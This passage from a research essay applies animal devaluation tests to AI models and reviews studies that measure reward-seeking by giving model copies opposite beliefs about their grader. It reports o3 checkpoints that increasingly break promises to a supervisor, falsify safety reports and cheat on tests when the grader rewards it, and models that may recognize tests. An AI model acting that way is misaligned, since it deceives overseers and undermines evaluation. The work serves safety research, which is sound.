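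Prompts and documents can also lower an outcome's value only if that value depends on the information in them. Someone who saves coupons to spend them will stop when the shop refuses them, but a hobbyist who likes the pictures will carry on. Similarly, if an edit has made the model value blue coupons for themselves, it may believe that the shop refuses them and still keep collecting. Penalties, by contrast, might deter even a collector who values the coupons for themselves.

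Experimenters can also devalue food by letting a rat eat its fill. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something similar for AI safety. It recommends giving models what they want when this is easy to provide, such as a guaranteed high score, so that they have less reason to cheat for it. Using this as a devaluation test would not require telling the model anything false. But the model might not trust the promise, and Redwood Research expects that some cheating will be hardwired and continue anyway, which a psychologist would call a habit.

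### Opposite beliefs about a grader

The closest large-scale relative of a devaluation test measures how much a model's behavior depends on what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want behaves identically to one that does what scores well. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader.

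In one experiment, the first copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the second copy, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then solved the same programming problems. If *f* is the use of comprehensions, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, users want the opposite) − *R*(grader wants the opposite, users want *f*)

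where *R* is the share of answers that have the feature. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with users, and zero if it ignores both.

A feature that already appears in 98% of answers can rise by at most two percentage points, so the researchers usually replaced each share with its log-odds, ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), before subtracting. They also repeated the experiment with quotation marks and error handling, and with the developer's leadership or a fictional European law in place of users.

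The documents need to describe two parties with opposite wishes because describing only one party's wishes proved uninformative. In early experiments with one party, models trained to please a known party changed their behavior by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed that they inferred the known party's wishes from those of the party in the documents. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that the documents might just bring comprehensions to mind. When the two parties disagree, neither explanation predicts that both copies of the model will follow the grader's wishes.

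### What the gap revealed

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest checkpoint and the latest, while the gaps between other parties changed much less. On two of the four main tests, however, the gap stayed flat or shrank slightly in some comparisons.

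The later checkpoints also mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning, so the gap might have grown only because their recall of the documents improved. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers in which the model correctly recalled the parties' wishes. But this check is limited, because on ten of the tests it included at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers.

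The most striking result came from a test of honesty. The model needed an editing tool to finish a programming task, but a supervisor would grant the necessary rights only if the model promised never to use the tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

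| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model could falsify safety reports, gave a similar result.

The researchers also tried the easier method of stating the parties' wishes in the prompt. Both checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the early one often had the larger gap, the opposite of the result with documents. The models often ignored the stated wishes unless they were also told to consider each party. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the disagreement as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Prompting could therefore detect an interest in the grader's wishes but couldn't reliably measure its strength.

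### Validation on models with known dispositions

To check that the method doesn't simply find that every model favors the grader, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please the leadership. On short Python problems, each version's gaps favored the party it had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, had a gap of 81 points in favor of the grader over users.

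The results for the user-pleasing version were less convincing. On three other tests it sided slightly with the grader, though less than the original model did. The researchers attribute this to training that was too weak to overcome the original model's leaning. That is plausible, but it also means the method can give the wrong answer when a disposition is shallow, as one created by an edit might be.

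A more independent check used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original, and 15 points for the cheating version of Kimi K2.5, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood Research had already judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly.

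### Approval as an end or a means

Even a very large gap doesn't show why a model does what the grader rewards. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want approval to avoid being retrained for bad scores. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both, since both kinds of model follow the grader's wishes while the grader is watching.

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues also differs from devaluation. Devaluing a rat's food leaves the rat's belief about the lever intact. They left the worth of approval alone and changed which behavior earns it, so in Heyes and Dickinson's terms they changed a belief rather than a desire. A large gap therefore shows what a model aims at but not that the model values it, because even a taxi driver with no opinion of his destination takes a new route when the address changes.

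The closest way to devalue approval would be to train a model on documents in which the grader's scores no longer affect anything. A model that wanted approval only to avoid retraining should then lose interest in the grader. A model that valued approval for its own sake might not, and a model whose policy simply follows the grader would not. Telling the last two apart would require experience that made approval itself unpleasant.

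### Short training, long training and a told copy

Schulz and Scheuber propose an experiment that lowers the worth of an outcome. It addresses a dispute about why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for outcomes that have become worthless. One theory is that their goal-directed control is weak, and the other is that repetition has made their habits too strong.

The proposal is to train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, by rewarding them for responding to cues. The experimenters then devalue an outcome, either by quietly cutting its reward to zero or by describing it as worthless, and test both copies without feedback. They also ask the copies which outcome each response earns, and silence the network's direct pathway from cue to response.

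If goal-directed control is weak, the agent should persist after short and long training alike, know little about which response earns what, and keep persisting when the pathway is silent. If habit is too strong, it should persist only after long training, know what each response earns, and become sensitive to devaluation again once the pathway is silent. (De Wit and colleagues take their failures to produce habits in people as evidence for the first theory, but the dispute about patients is unresolved.)

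Their main worry is that a language model may reproduce what people have written. Psychology textbooks describe how the length of an animal's training changes its response to devaluation. A model trained on them might show the same pattern without having either a goal or a habit.

Schulz and Scheuber showed how serious this problem can be with a published experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read stories of trauma and fell after it read a relaxation exercise. They asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. The scores therefore can't show whether GPT-4 was in a state resembling anxiety or was continuing a familiar kind of text. Schulz and Scheuber also reviewed 43 published studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced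 comparable states in them, and found none that had ruled out the second explanation with such predictions or a similar test.

A forecast like this works only if the forecasting models can read whatever caused the change. When training caused it, Schulz and Scheuber suggest using a "told copy", the model from before training with the training history written in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the description was enough to produce the behavior; otherwise, training did something the description could not. But the told copy must first show on another task that it can use such descriptions, and even then, reading about an experience may not have the same effect as training on it.

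Silencing is more informative because the model receives the same text before and after, so any change in behavior must come from the change inside the network. But researchers have to find a pathway they can silence separately, and current networks rarely have such cleanly separable parts.

### A proposed protocol for an edited language model

The two designs could work together on the errand-running model. This is a proposal, which nobody appears to have carried out.

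The researchers train one agent briefly and another at length to collect red coupons. They first check that an unedited copy of each stops collecting red coupons after training on documents in which the shop refuses them. They then edit both agents to collect blue coupons and make three copies of each.

Each copy trains on its own set of documents. All three sets mention red, blue and green coupons equally often, but the shop refuses a different color in each. Any activation edit stays off during this training. The researchers then freeze the copies and switch the edit back on. In the test, the only coupon is blue and lies a short detour from the agent's route, and the agent never reaches the shop. Each run starts a new conversation.

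The numbers below are invented.

| Copy of the edited agent | Shop accepts | Shop refuses | Takes the detour for the blue coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue devalued | Red and green | Blue | 60 of 200 |
| Red devalued | Blue and green | Red | 146 of 200 |
| Control | Blue and red | Green | 150 of 200 |

The control serves both arms of the experiment, so the devaluation sensitivities are

*S*(new) = 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45

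*S*(original) = 0.75 − 0.73 = 0.02

Under the two-arm design, this pattern suggests an installed value. That interpretation needs support from a told version of the experiment, in which unedited copies train on the same documents and then read in their prompts that they have been collecting blue coupons and want more. Suppose the told control takes the detour in 78% of runs and the told copy with blue devalued does so in 34%. This 44-point drop nearly matches the edited agent's 45, so the edited agent may only be role-playing a coupon collector. It may still have an installed value, which would produce the same drop, but the experiment can't show it. If the told copies also went for blue coupons but barely reacted to the news about the shop, role-play would be a poor explanation.

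If only the agent with long training keeps taking the detour after blue coupons are devalued, the edit may be triggering an old habit of picking up coupons. Researchers could test this by silencing the pathway from seeing a coupon to picking it up, if they can find it, in both the control and the copy with blue devalued. If the control then still collects blue coupons and the other copy stops, the agent had a value that its habit was overriding.

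If agents persist after both short and long training, the edit may have redirected a pointer, or the agent may be like the hobbyist. The researchers could then apply the point penalties from the separate task to fresh copies of the edited agent. A selective drop would suggest that the agent values blue coupons for themselves, as long as the controls show no spillover through shared weights.

### What could spoil the result

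The agent might not believe the documents. A shop's change of policy is much easier to believe than a new law of gravity, so this example should be fairly safe. Asking each copy which coupons the shop accepts is one check, but the answers can mislead. After one of Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the leadership-pleasing model correctly reported what European law required only 27% of the time. Some of its wrong answers showed that it remembered the law but chose to please the leadership. When the researchers trained it only on the documents about the law, it answered correctly every time. An edited agent that is fond of blue coupons might likewise say the shop accepts them even after learning that it doesn't. Indirect questions, such as asking the agent to write a sign for the shop's window, would also help.

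Document training can also make a topic more prominent. Both versions of the honesty documents reduced promise-breaking at the early checkpoint to well below its original rate, perhaps because they repeatedly mentioned honesty. Documents about coupons might likewise make coupons more prominent in every copy, so the three sets should differ only in which color the shop refuses. Comparing the control with a copy that had no document training would show how much the training changed the control.

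Conversely, the agent may know about the refusal but not think of it while running errands. Højmark and colleagues' models could often answer questions about the documents but failed to use the information in tasks. To make the information easier to recall, the researchers left out the ordinary web pages and an opening tag that Slocum and colleagues had used to stop models from bringing up new beliefs everywhere. Recall was still low in some tests. An agent that takes the detour without mentioning the shop in its reasoning may not have recalled the refusal, so its persistence is weak evidence about its values.

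Another risk is that the agent recognizes the test. If it suspects that someone planted the story about the shop, it may do whatever it thinks the experimenters want. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 responses for such suspicion and found one in which a model wondered whether the planted information was a distraction. That is encouraging, but the search could only find doubts that a model put into words, and the researchers expect more capable models to be better at noticing planted beliefs.

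Finally, training on documents may weaken the edit. The three models that had learned to please a particular party chose that party's preferred action in 67% to 72% of cases before this training and in 37% to 46% afterwards, although they still favored that party about three times as often as either of the others. Those preferences came from ordinary training on thousands of examples, and an edit to a few hundred weights could be more fragile. If the control had almost stopped choosing blue coupons, devaluation would have little left to reduce.

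Putting the documents before the edit would avoid this loss, but it would ruin the test, because an edit that raises the worth of blue coupons could overwrite the lower worth that the agent had just learned. With Sutradhar and Roger's tag, the researchers could edit first and devalue afterwards without further training. Models trained on documents about a single false claim also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model trained to believe tagged claims kept most of that ability. But the tag would put the news about the shop back in the prompt, where a capable agent is more likely to recognize it as part of a test.
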